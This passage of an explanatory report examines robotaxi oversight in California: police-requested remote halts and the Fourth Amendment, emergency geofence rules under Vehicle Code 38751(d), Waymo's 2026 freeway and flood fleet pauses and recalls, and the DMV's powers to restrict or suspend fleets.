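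Another stop followed in San Francisco just before 4 a.m. on September 3. Acting on a tip from Waymo, police arrested two juveniles and found a loaded rifle without a serial number, according to Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*. The article doesn't establish whether police or the company stopped the car. San Mateo remains the closer example of a remote halt that held passengers for the police, and the available evidence suggests that halt was the company's idea.

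### When stopping the car seizes the passenger

Who initiated the stop matters under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Police seize a person when they restrain that person's movement through force or a show of authority. A brief seizure generally requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard.

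In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), a deputy sheriff stopped a car to check its registration without an adequate reason. The deputy recognized the front-seat passenger, Bruce Brendlin, as a possible parole violator, and a search turned up drug equipment. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the stop had seized Brendlin as well as the driver, because a reasonable passenger wouldn't have felt free to leave. Brendlin could therefore challenge the stop and the evidence it produced.

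It is harder to say whether a traffic stop seizes a taxi passenger. California had warned the Court that every taxi and bus passenger would count as seized whenever police pulled the driver over for running a red light. The Court replied in a footnote that passengers and police have different expectations in a taxi or bus than in a private car, but that the test would still be whether a reasonable person in the passenger's position would feel free to end the encounter. If police stop a robotaxi over its driving, a passenger might reasonably get out and hail another. If they stop it because of the passenger, a reasonable passenger is much less likely to feel free to leave.

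A remote halt also raises the question of whether the company or the police stopped the car. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private companies acting on their own, but it applies when they act as instruments of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to private railroads' drug tests, even those that federal rules authorized but didn't require, because the government had encouraged them. A remote assistant who halts a car at an officer's request is more clearly acting for the government, especially in California, which requires assistants to follow first responders' instructions.

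The halt itself in San Mateo was probably a private act if Waymo stopped the car on its own initiative and then told the police, but it would have been the police's responsibility if an officer on the phone had asked for it. The same employee might use the same software in both cases, and the passengers would see no difference.

Courts would also have to decide when the seizure began. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police seize a driver when a roadblock they set up for that purpose stops the car. By that reasoning, a remote halt ordered by police could seize the passenger as soon as the car stops. The argument against this is that a passenger can open the door and walk away. Luna said the boys in San Mateo weren't locked in and could have left before officers arrived. The argument would fail if the doors were locked, and the boys were clearly seized once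 armed officers surrounded the car.

The report of gunfire probably gave police enough reason to stop the boys, whoever halted the car. The legal problem is more serious when the grounds are weak, and the ruse makes it worse. Brendlin knew that a deputy had stopped the car, so he could contest the stop in court. A passenger who is told that the car has a fault may never find out that police ordered the halt, especially if officers find nothing and let the passenger go. The evidence would then be in the operator's records, if it kept any.

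### A suspect near a school and a witness leaving a protest

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at knifepoint and leaves in a robotaxi. The shop's camera shows him getting in, so a detective knows which car to look for. Twenty minutes later the car is approaching a primary school as the children come out. The detective calls the operator on its emergency line and asks it to stop the car immediately because of the children.

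The detective wants the car stopped to catch the man inside, though the school makes this sound like a safety request. An empty robotaxi could drive past the school without bothering anyone. The camera footage gives good grounds for stopping the man, but stopping the car immediately would leave him beside a crowd of children with a knife in his possession. It would be safer to let the car pass the school and pull over in a quieter street where officers are waiting. If there were signs that he meant to attack the school, the car should turn off before it got there.

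The operator's employee can't verify the robbery or the knife in 30 seconds, but can see where the car will stop, which the detective may not know. So the most useful reply is to tell the detective that the car is about to reach the school gates and ask where officers can meet it.

Suppose a woman films police officers hitting a demonstrator and leaves the protest in a robotaxi. A sergeant wants her name and her video. He calls the operator and asks it to bring the car back because, he says, the streets are unsafe.

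If the streets are unsafe, the car should keep driving away from them. Nobody would call an empty robotaxi back to a protest, so the request is about the woman, whom the sergeant doesn't suspect of anything. The closest precedent in his favor is *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), in which the Supreme Court allowed police to stop drivers briefly at a checkpoint and ask about a fatal hit-and-run. Those officers stopped every car, usually for a few seconds. Bringing back one chosen passenger would take much longer, and the police would be detaining a witness to their own conduct.

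The employee should refuse to turn the car around. The sergeant can still apply to a court for the booking record and the car's exterior video, and the operator can preserve both until a judge decides. The woman's own video is on her phone, and the sergeant would need her consent or separate legal grounds to get it.

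## Emergency geofences

To set an emergency geofence, a dispatcher or an officer specifies an area and a length of time, and the operator must direct its robotaxis to leave the area or stay out of it. The geofence applies to the whole fleet at once, while phoning the operator can get one robotaxi out of a fire crew's way when others may already be heading for the same street.

News reports also use the word "geofence" for other boundaries:

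| Boundary | Who sets it | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted service area | The operator, with the DMV's approval | When the operator or the DMV changes it | The parts of Los Angeles where Waymo may drive |
| Company exclusion zone | The operator | When the operator chooses | Downtown Los Angeles in June 2025 |
| Event restriction | The city and the operator | On a date known in advance | San Francisco's waterfront during Fleet Week |
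| Emergency geofence | An emergency response official | When the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it | The blocks around a warehouse fire |

A car's software may well treat all four the same way, as streets it can't use. But Waymo can lift its own exclusion zone whenever it likes, whereas it must direct its cars away from an emergency geofence for as long as the official specifies.

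### How an official sends one

The power comes from section 38751(d) of the Vehicle Code, the next part of the law that governs the emergency phone line. California lays down this procedure:

1. An official notifies the operator that they wish to begin sending geofence messages. The operator then has 30 business days to supply all the information needed to send and receive them.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies a location and gives an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
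3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the operator directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The order lapses at the end of the stated time, unless an official extends it.

Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send emergency geofence messages, and the list is open-ended. A paramedic can therefore order every robotaxi out of a neighbourhood, despite having no guaranteed access to the override in an individual car. The California DMV counts "law enforcement" as first responders and does not limit the term to state and local agencies, so a federal immigration agent could arguably claim this power.

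Including dispatchers makes the power faster to use, because they often hear of an emergency first and can send a geofence while the first fire engine is still on its way.

An emergency is "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services. A burst gas main qualifies, but a parade doesn't, however much traffic it causes, because it is scheduled in advance.

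The official can describe the location by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and can send the message by any commonly available means. This flexibility helps a dispatcher who is short of time, but it can leave the size of the area unclear. "Sixth and Guadalupe" might mean the crossing itself or everything within three blocks of it. The law sets no default distance, so the dispatcher and the operator would do well to agree on one when they set up the channel.

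Even with a clear boundary, a car half a mile from the edge needs three minutes to leave at 10 mph, in addition to the operator's two minutes. In heavy traffic it may not get out at all. A geofence is therefore better at keeping cars out of an area than at clearing those already inside.

Driverless trucks must obey geofences too. The law exempts the heavier ones from its rules on voice links and overrides, but not from its geofence rule.

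### From a ban to a duty to give directions

The California DMV's first draft of its regulations, published in April 2025, was stricter than the statute. The statute calls the zone inside a geofence an "avoidance area" but doesn't define the term. The draft defined it as a place where no autonomous vehicle could operate until the agency that had sent the message allowed travel to resume. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* described this definition as duplicating the statute, but the statute doesn't ban operation in the area, and orders under it expire automatically.

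San Francisco objected to how orders would end. SFMTA (2025), in comments prepared with the city's police and fire departments, argued that clearing every area would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time. Some emergencies restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return before the last crew has left. The city asked the DMV to return to the law's wording.

The city had many complaints about robotaxis but still wanted their exclusion to end automatically. Otherwise, as in the first draft, an operator whose cars were still shut out after a fire would have had to get the city to lift the exclusion, probably by calling a dispatcher. The change also means that if someone forgets about an order, the cars can return while the fire is still burning, whereas under the first draft they would have been kept out after it was over.

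The California DMV rewrote the definition in December 2025. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department agreed with commenters that the draft was inconsistent with the Vehicle Code and went beyond the law on geofence messages. It attributes these comments only to "stakeholders", but credits the industry by name for changes to the definitions of remote assistant and remote driver. San Francisco's argument was about duration. Operators had more reason to welcome the other half of the change, which replaced a ban on operating in the area with a duty to direct cars away from it.

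California DMV's *Express Terms*, which shows the old and new wording together, also narrows the grounds for an emergency. The draft had included "any risk to public safety" that arose suddenly and demanded immediate action. The revised text dropped those words to match the statute.

When the DMV announced the final regulations on April 28, 2026, its press release described a rule closer to the one it had abandoned:

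| | First draft | Adopted definition | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | No autonomous vehicle operates in the area | The operator directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | Cars inside must exit, and no others may enter |
| When it ends | When the agency that sent the message reopens the area | At the end of the stated time or its extension | When the incident is over |

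Suppose a dispatcher sends a geofence at 9:00 and the operator instructs its fleet at 9:02, but at 9:20 a car enters the area because its software has misread the boundary. Under the first draft, the car would have been operating in a forbidden area. Under the adopted definition, the operator can argue that it met its duty by instructing its fleet at 9:02. As the press release describes the rule, the car has violated the restriction, and the operator's permit may be at risk.

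The California DMV's press release isn't law, and further down it correctly describes the duty as directing the fleet within two minutes. Still, an operator would be unwise to rely on that narrower wording if its cars kept driving into fires. A fire captain cares whether the street is empty, and knowing when the company sent its instruction mainly helps in working out what went wrong.

### When leaving is the wrong thing to do

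Under the law, the operator can tell its cars to leave an area or to avoid it, but sometimes a car should stay where it is. In December 2025, San Francisco told the DMV about an overturned car near a freeway on-ramp, with injured people inside and as many as five or six autonomous vehicles lined up close by. According to SFMTA (2025), firefighters couldn't tell from outside whether the vehicles would stay put, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. An order to leave the area could have caused the movement they feared.

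The city also described robotaxis that came too close to an emergency and then, according to their operators, couldn't move because crews or equipment were too near. A robotaxi with a fire hose on either side can't leave a geofenced area without damaging a hose or waiting for someone to move one. The crew can use the phone line or the car's voice link to keep that car still. The law doesn't rank the crew's instruction against the geofence, but the sensible reading is that the instruction governs the car beside the crew and the geofence governs the rest of the fleet.

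The adopted wording handles a trapped car better than the first draft would have, because an operator can direct its fleet to leave and still let that car wait. The first draft would have banned operation, and lawyers could have argued over whether a stationary car with its driving system switched on was operating.

### A passenger who lives inside

The law makes no exception for robotaxis carrying passengers. If a passenger's home is inside a six-block geofence, the car has to let her out at the edge. She can walk the rest of the way or take an ordinary taxi, which the geofence doesn't affect. If a street is too dangerous for any traffic, the police have to close it separately.

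Walking a few blocks to keep a fire crew's route clear is a minor inconvenience for most people. The burden is much greater for someone who uses a wheelchair, or when the order covers half the city. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith raised a similar concern about keeping robotaxis away from major events. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he pointed out that janitors on late shifts still need a way home and hospital technicians need a way to work. He accepted such restrictions as a short-term solution in some situations, but not as a permanent one.

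A resident who wants to leave the area has a stronger claim. During a wildfire, a geofence could turn back empty cars that people have hailed to escape. The official can avoid this by drawing a smaller area or leaving an evacuation route outside it, but only if somebody thinks of it in time. The law doesn't provide for a geofence that lets in cars on their way to pick people up.

### Two orders at once

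Suppose the fire department sends a geofence for the streets around a burning warehouse until 1 a.m., and the police send an overlapping one for a crime scene two blocks away until 3 a.m. At 1 a.m. the operator can reopen the streets that only the fire department had closed, but the overlap stays closed until 3 a.m. Under the DMV's first draft, the operator would have needed clearance from both agencies.

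A car in the fire department's area is harder to direct if the only way out runs through the police's area. The fire department's order requires the operator to direct the car to leave, but the police's order requires the operator to keep it off the streets it would need. The law gives neither order priority. The car could pull over while the operator asks the two agencies which route they prefer, but stopping beside a warehouse fire isn't obviously safer than driving past a crime scene.

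The law lets "an emergency response official" extend an order, but doesn't require that official to be the one who sent it. This is useful when a shift changes, but it also means that a police officer could extend a fire captain's order after the captain no longer needs it. The law has no procedure for ending an order early, although an official who can set the duration can presumably withdraw the order.

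### An area around a protest

A march that organizers announced a week ago doesn't justify an emergency geofence by itself, because it isn't sudden or unexpected. A geofence is justified if people start setting cars on fire. In cases between these, the official has to judge whether something has happened that demands immediate action.

There are good reasons to keep robotaxis away from a violent crowd. A car that stops for people in the road can't drive off when they attack it, and a burning car endangers everyone nearby. But the geofence would also remove the cars' cameras, which record the police as well as the demonstrators. The law requires an officer's message to give a location and a duration but not to describe the emergency, so an operator with two minutes to respond can't tell whether the officer fears arson or wants fewer cameras.

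It can be hard to find out why robotaxis have disappeared from a protest, as an earlier case in Los Angeles showed. During protests against immigration raids on June 7 and 8, 2025, people set at least five Waymo cars on fire. Waymo then removed its cars from downtown by temporarily disabling their ability to drive into the area, 404 Media (2025) reported. It continued to serve other parts of the city.

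Waymo's explanations for removing the cars differed in emphasis. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025) reported that the company had removed them "with guidance from" the Los Angeles police. In a statement to Fortune (2025), Waymo attributed the removal to "an abundance of caution" and said it was working with the police and other authorities to assess the situation. A police spokesperson told LAist that the department knew nothing about the cars and had learned of the fires from television.

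The spokesperson may not have known what another officer had told Waymo. But the police could not have ordered the withdrawal under section 38751(d), which took effect a year later, and Waymo never said it had been ordered to withdraw. The company most likely made the decision itself after talking to someone in the department. It is still unknown what that person asked for, if anything.

Waymo went further the next weekend, ahead of more protests. It suspended service throughout Los Angeles and reduced it in San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, according to Geek News Central (2025), citing Wired. A spokesperson confirmed the changes but declined to explain them. On Friday afternoon, the app showed some San Francisco riders a message that all the cars were busy, without mentioning the reduced service.

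An emergency geofence could make a withdrawal like the first one easier to trace, because there would be a message specifying an area and a time. But the law doesn't require anyone to keep that message, and a police department that preferred not to leave a record could still offer informal "guidance".

### Few checks on the sender

The full text of section 38751 contains some checks on the official and leaves out several others:

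| Matter | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | An emergency must exist | Whether the message has to describe it |
| Sender | An emergency response official | How the operator confirms who sent the message |
| Area | The message must identify a location | How large the area may be |
| Time | An initial duration, reasonably assessed | The longest duration, and how often officials may extend it |
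| Response | Direction to the fleet within two minutes | When the last car must be out |
| Record | Nothing | Whether anyone logs, publishes or reviews the order |

The statute also provides little scrutiny of operators' compliance. The certificate of compliance that an operator needs to renew its permit doesn't cover geofences. In June 2025, SFMTA proposed a working group of local officials and first responders to advise the DMV on several matters, including how well operators respond to geofence messages. Without a record of when each message arrived and when the last car left, the group would have to rely mostly on its members' memories.

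Light checks make sense for a small, brief order. If 1,200 robotaxis were spread evenly over San Francisco's 47 square miles, a six-block geofence would contain about one. A mistaken order would make a few passengers walk a short distance, while requiring the dispatcher to fill in a form first might delay a fire crew by several minutes. The law applies the same checks to a geofence with a one-mile radius, which would contain about 80 cars, and to one around the whole city, which would contain them all.

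The lack of a rule on identification also matters more as the area grows. A prankster who impersonates a dispatcher and clears six blocks does little harm, so the operator can act first and verify later. If the message covers the whole city, the operator has a much stronger reason to call back and verify it first, but still has only two minutes.

### The first five months

No published account seems to describe an official using section 38751(d) between July 1 and early December 2026. Officials may still have used it, because the statute doesn't require the sender or the operator to announce an order.

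Waymo cars got stuck around the Fourth of July fireworks, three days after the law took effect. This was the first obvious occasion for an emergency geofence, but an official who had asked on July 1 to begin sending geofences might have had to wait until mid-August for the necessary information. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre to resolve the problems.

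It is doubtful that a geofence would have helped once the streets had filled up on July 4th. In an email cited in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026), Uber blamed Waymo for blocking key roads and reported that two-thirds of its own drivers in the Presidio, the parkland beside the Golden Gate Bridge, were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m. A line of stalled Waymo cars had closed off one connecting road. Ordering those cars to leave would have achieved nothing, though an earlier order could have kept more from joining them. Mayor Lurie wrote that the manual overrides for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed, so the usual way of moving a stuck car may have failed too.

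It is also unclear whether the city could lawfully have sent such an order in the afternoon. The holiday crowds were larger than expected, but the fireworks were scheduled. If there was an emergency, it began when the jams threatened people's safety or stopped public transport, which was after the best time for a geofence.

San Francisco set a geofence in advance for Fleet Week in October, a naval celebration with an air show. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that Waymo and Zoox could not operate in much of the Marina District and the Embarcadero or anywhere in the Presidio. SFMTA said this was the first geofence for Fleet Week, but that it commonly used them for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina.

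Section 38751(d) can't easily be the basis for these restrictions, since Fleet Week is neither sudden nor unexpected. The companies presumably agreed to them. Before the law existed, Waymo had similarly sent fewer cars downtown during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November 2023 so that its fleet would observe the security zones, as KTVU's *Waymo to cut back on downtown vehicles during APEC summit* reported. With weeks to prepare, a city can discuss the boundary with the operator and warn passengers, but a dispatcher responding to a building fire needs a company that has to act within two minutes.

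Comparable powers are hard to find elsewhere in the United States. The Texas rules of 2026 rely on licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1. These plans can explain how to request an exclusion zone, but the companies write them. In July, NHTSA gave robotaxi companies until the end of the month to make changes to keep their cars from blocking first responders, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The deadline pressures companies to improve their cars everywhere, but it doesn't give local dispatchers the power to order cars out of a street.

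## When an operator pauses its own fleet

An operator can, on its own authority, impose much wider and longer restrictions than an emergency geofence, which keeps robotaxis out of a few streets for a few hours. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off every freeway it served, and the first freeway trips resumed ten weeks later.

A fleet pause rarely stops every car. The operator can refuse new bookings while passengers finish their trips, and tell empty cars to park or return to a depot. Waymo combined these steps during San Francisco's power cut. An operator can also keep its service running but stop using one type of road. Waymo did this in May, when it paused freeway routes but continued trips on ordinary streets, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

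All these methods leave cars driving for a while with whatever fault prompted the pause, but halting every car at once would be more dangerous. A car at 65 mph covers 95 feet a second, and the driver behind doesn't expect it to stop. A Waymo car that needs to pull over on a freeway is meant to take an exit and stop on a nearby road, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). An instant halt would leave it in its lane, and would leave other cars on rail crossings or outside fire stations.

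Restarting the stopped cars would also take time. Suppose an order stops 3,000 moving robotaxis where they are, and 70 remote assistants each take a minute to restart a car. The last car would wait 43 minutes, even if none needed a tow truck. If the cars instead finished their trips and parked, most could be off the road within half an hour without blocking anyone.

Letting cars finish their trips is too slow if, say, a new software release makes them run red lights. The operator could then tell each car to stop at the first safe place, which might take a minute or two on a city street and longer on a freeway.

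### Thirteen closed work zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, after what it described as millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests (Waymo, 2025). The first incident in its later recall report to NHTSA occurred on April 11, 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19.

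Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. According to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the restriction applied to Phoenix. Waymo's report does not include the restriction's start or end date.

On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes.

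That day, a passenger named Elliot Slade posted a video of a freeway ride in the Bay Area. He wrote that the car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. SFist (2026) noted that Waymo named no particular incident when it announced the pause, so it isn't clear whether the video influenced the decision. Waymo made the public announcement on May 21, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

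Waymo said in its defence that its cars got through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure isn't limited to closed freeway lanes, or even to freeways, so it is of little use in judging how often the software failed at those closures.

The committee's choice in April to restrict freeway driving locally, rather than close all the freeways, was a defensible first response because the two groups of incidents had partly different causes. Better information about planned closures would have helped in Phoenix, where the cars missed signs on the ramps, but a car already on the freeway has to recognise the cones beside it. However, cars in California ran the same generation of the driving system, and six entries in just over a week were a good reason to test how it handled other kinds of closure before letting it continue on freeways there.

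A second internal body, the Safety Board, took up the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall, which covered 3,871 cars. Waymo installed new software between June 16 and June 29, according to the amended report it filed with NHTSA in July. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, ranked those zones above other freeway hazards, and slowed a car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

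Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car received the update. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow. Riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval.

Resuming service in stages limits the harm from a failed remedy only if the company looks hard for failures before each new stage. Waymo's remedy didn't stop its cars from entering closed lanes again in the autumn. California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide for a second time.

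### Floods in six cities

The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo restricted its service the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars, although there was no permanent remedy yet.

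The restriction failed a month later. During storms in Atlanta on May 20, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded street and got stuck. EVwire reported Waymo's explanation that the flooding came before the National Weather Service issued its alerts. If so, part of the problem was that the restriction relied on those alerts and couldn't keep cars away from streets that flooded before they were issued.

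Waymo then halted service in whole cities. On May 21 it said it had done so in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio was already paused. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. Waymo described the pauses in Dallas and Houston as precautions.

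The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* described the failed measure as a software patch less than two weeks old. Waymo said the restriction was a month old, so the company had had more time to discover that it was too weak.

### From the first incident to the pause

The table uses Waymo's filings to compare how quickly the company responded to each problem. It also includes Waymo's response to cars that passed stopped school buses, taken from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and Cruise's response to the pedestrian crash of October 2023.

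| Problem | First known incident | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeways, Phoenix | April 11, 2026 | Local freeway restriction, April 20 or later | At least 9 days |
| Closed freeways, all areas | April 11, 2026 | Wider freeway pause, May 19 | 38 days, but 1 day after the Bay Area entries |
| Floods, selected times and roads | April 20, 2026 | Restriction, April 20 | Same day |
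| Floods, Atlanta | May 20, 2026 | Citywide pause, by May 21 | 1 day at most |
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | No pause recorded; software update from November 5 | 44 days to the first updates |
| Cruise's pedestrian crash | October 2, 2023 | Nationwide driverless pause, October 26 | 24 days |

Waymo moved fastest when several failures happened in one night or a car was left standing in water. It took much longer to treat a local problem as a national one. The 38 days look slow partly because of hindsight, since the Phoenix incidents didn't prove that cars would drive between cones in California, but the school bus case is harder to excuse.

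Waymo found the first school bus incident through its own monitoring, and no police officer had issued a citation. In October, its engineers traced the behavior to an August software release that had changed how the system predicted what other vehicles would do. The system could wrongly calculate that a waiting robotaxi was blocking the bus, and then move the car on to clear the road.

On October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the usual release schedule. The cars received it between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14, while the update was still going out.

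The committee could have kept cars off certain streets when buses pick up and drop off children, which Austin's school district later asked Waymo to do. It could also have gone back to the release before August, since the fault had appeared only in the new one, but that wasn't obviously safer because it might have restored older faults. Neither option appears in the filing's chronology.

Cruise didn't need to wait for more data before pausing its fleet, because its managers knew the day after the crash that their car had driven on with a woman underneath. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days later. The company said it did this to rebuild public trust, not because of any new incident.

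The pause covered Cruise's operations beyond California, but the company began it more than three weeks after learning of the danger, and only after losing its permits in its main market.

### A recall may leave every car in service

In a recall, a manufacturer tells NHTSA that its product has a safety defect and commits to fixing it for free. Carmakers sometimes also warn owners not to drive until the repair is done, but a recall doesn't by itself take a car off the road. With robotaxis, it is easy to confuse a recall with taking the cars off the road, because the operator can install the fix without bringing any of them to a garage.

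Waymo filed some of its recalls after it had already repaired the cars. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars over software that predated a November 7, 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Every car affected by the school bus fault had the new software 15 days before the Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo also finished the update for a fault involving police hand signals on November 6, 2026, and filed that recall on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the recall stemmed from a collision after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer.

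In both the freeway and flood cases, Waymo first restricted its cars, then announced a recall, and finished the repair last, if at all. It paused freeway driving 20 days before deciding on the recall, although the title of Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) puts the recall first.

A recall is more useful as a record of what happened than as a way to stop cars. Waymo's public statement in May mentioned "recent technical learnings", while its recall report gave the number of cars and the dates of the committee's meetings. Waymo must also send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as the agency reminded it in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

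The record comes late, though. Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect after determining that the defect exists. Waymo reported the freeway defect on June 12, four days after the Safety Board's decision but two months after the first car drove past a closure sign in Phoenix.

### Why the operator should have this power, and why it may not use it

The best argument for letting the operator decide when to pause is that nobody else knows as much. No regulator could have acted on the school bus incident of September 22, because only Waymo had noticed it. The operator can also act everywhere it operates at once. In May, Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways in Los Angeles and Miami, although all 13 entries in the recall report were in Phoenix and the Bay Area. A state regulator could not have ordered this in other states and might have struggled to justify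 it even in its own.

Speed is also a good argument, but the evidence for it is limited. An operator that can reach its whole fleet over the air can probably impose a restriction within minutes. Waymo decided on its flood restriction and applied it within a day. None of these cases shows the whole process taking minutes, and during the power cut Waymo kept accepting passengers for almost three hours after it began calling cars back.

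But pausing also has drawbacks. Trips take longer without freeways, and Curry noted that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow rides before Waymo began using them. Waymo was also aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, while Tesla and Zoox were expanding. Every day of a pause makes that target harder to reach and helps Waymo's competitors.

Even so, Waymo doesn't always put revenue first. It gave up freeway trips to San Francisco's airport just before a holiday weekend and closed its service in Dallas and Houston as a precaution. It also has a commercial reason to be careful because, as Cruise found, one terrible crash could cost it far more than a few weeks of slower rides.

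The greater problem is that the company judges the safety of its own fleet. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a program in which anyone at the company can report a possible safety problem. Waymo treated a problem as urgent if the remaining risk was high and allowed a slower timetable if it was lower. This is sensible, but how quickly a problem is handled then depends heavily on how the company rates the risk.

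Before deciding on the school bus recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass buses. That comparison can help show whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, but it is a poor guide to whether a company should keep running software with a known fault, particularly when the company could restrict the cars for an hour or two around school times. An outsider who didn't stand to lose rides might have asked for that restriction before comparing the rates.

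Waymo told state and federal regulators about the freeway restriction in May, according to a statement quoted by Curry. It didn't need their agreement to begin the pause. Requiring their agreement would be a mistake, because an operator that has to ask permission to stop will sometimes stop too late. The cases give more reason to worry that an operator will fail to pause its fleet or will end a pause too soon.

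### Protecting a command that reaches every car

On April 20, Waymo changed the operating limits of 3,791 cars. Anyone who gained control of the system used to make such changes could strand passengers in several cities or block roads during an emergency. An employee might also cause this harm by misusing their access or selecting the wrong city.

The cars should accept a command only if they can verify that it came from the operator, and the operator should limit who can send commands and keep a record of each one. It can require a second person's approval for orders that would affect many moving cars. Refusing new bookings needs less protection because a mistake mostly costs fares, and a manager who sees cars driving into floodwater shouldn't have to find a colleague first.

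Limiting what a fleet-wide command can do also helps. If the strongest order is to take no new passengers and park in a safe place, a false command will disrupt the service but won't leave cars standing in freeway lanes. The command that ends a pause needs at least as much protection as the one that starts it, since a false one could send cars back onto a flooded road.

California's 2018 rules for commercial driverless cars made operators certify that their vehicles met current industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, including "false vehicle control commands". Cybersecurity guidance from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is voluntary for carmakers, but a security weakness can still count as a safety defect. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers showed they could interfere with one remotely.

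The European Union and Japan, where Waymo plans to start service in Tokyo, apply a stricter rule, UN Regulation 155. A manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, from design to monitoring cars already on the road. The risks it must consider include attacks on its servers and employees abusing their access, the two that matter most for a fleet-wide stop. The regulation still lets the company decide how many people must approve such a stop.

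## When a regulator may restrict or suspend a fleet

Waymo began its May 2026 freeway pause on its own authority and could end it the same way, but only California's DMV can lift the restriction it placed on the company on November 11. The DMV can act against a fleet if it finds an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard, and which of the two it finds largely determines how soon the cars have to stop.

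### Two tests

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the half of the April 2026 regulations that governs commercial service, allows the department to act against an operator whose cars pose an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The department applies the same test when it first decides whether to allow the cars on the road. Every car poses some risk, so the word "unreasonable" suggests a comparison. The department can consider how often a fault appears, how badly it could hurt someone, and how human drivers handle the same situation.

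An imminent hazard is harder to establish. The California DMV defines it as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur, or get worse, unless operations are stopped or reduced before an investigation of the risk is complete. A car that drives off with someone underneath it, as a Cruise car did in October 2023, would fit the part of the definition about an injury getting worse. The definition includes nothing about human drivers or the benefits of the service.

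Requiring a hazard to be imminent makes the length of the investigation matter. Waymo recorded 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes in the 40 days to November 9, 2026. If each one carried a 2% chance of severely injuring someone (an invented figure), the chance of at least one severe injury during a 40-day investigation would be 20%. At that rate, the cars would enter closed lanes about 50 times during a six-month investigation, and the chance would be 64%. The same fault is therefore easier to call imminent when the investigation will be slow. That is sensible, although it means a well-staffed department could find fewer imminent hazards than a poorly staffed one.

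The procedure depends on the kind of permit:

| | Testing permits | Deployment permits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in ordinary cases | 15 days before a suspension or revocation | 30 days before a suspension, revocation or restriction |
| Imminent hazard | The DMV must act immediately | The DMV may act immediately |
| Other grounds for immediate action | None in the same provision | Eight, including misrepresenting safety information and an open recall of the driving system |
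| Deadline to request a hearing | 60 days | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect; 5 days after an immediate order |
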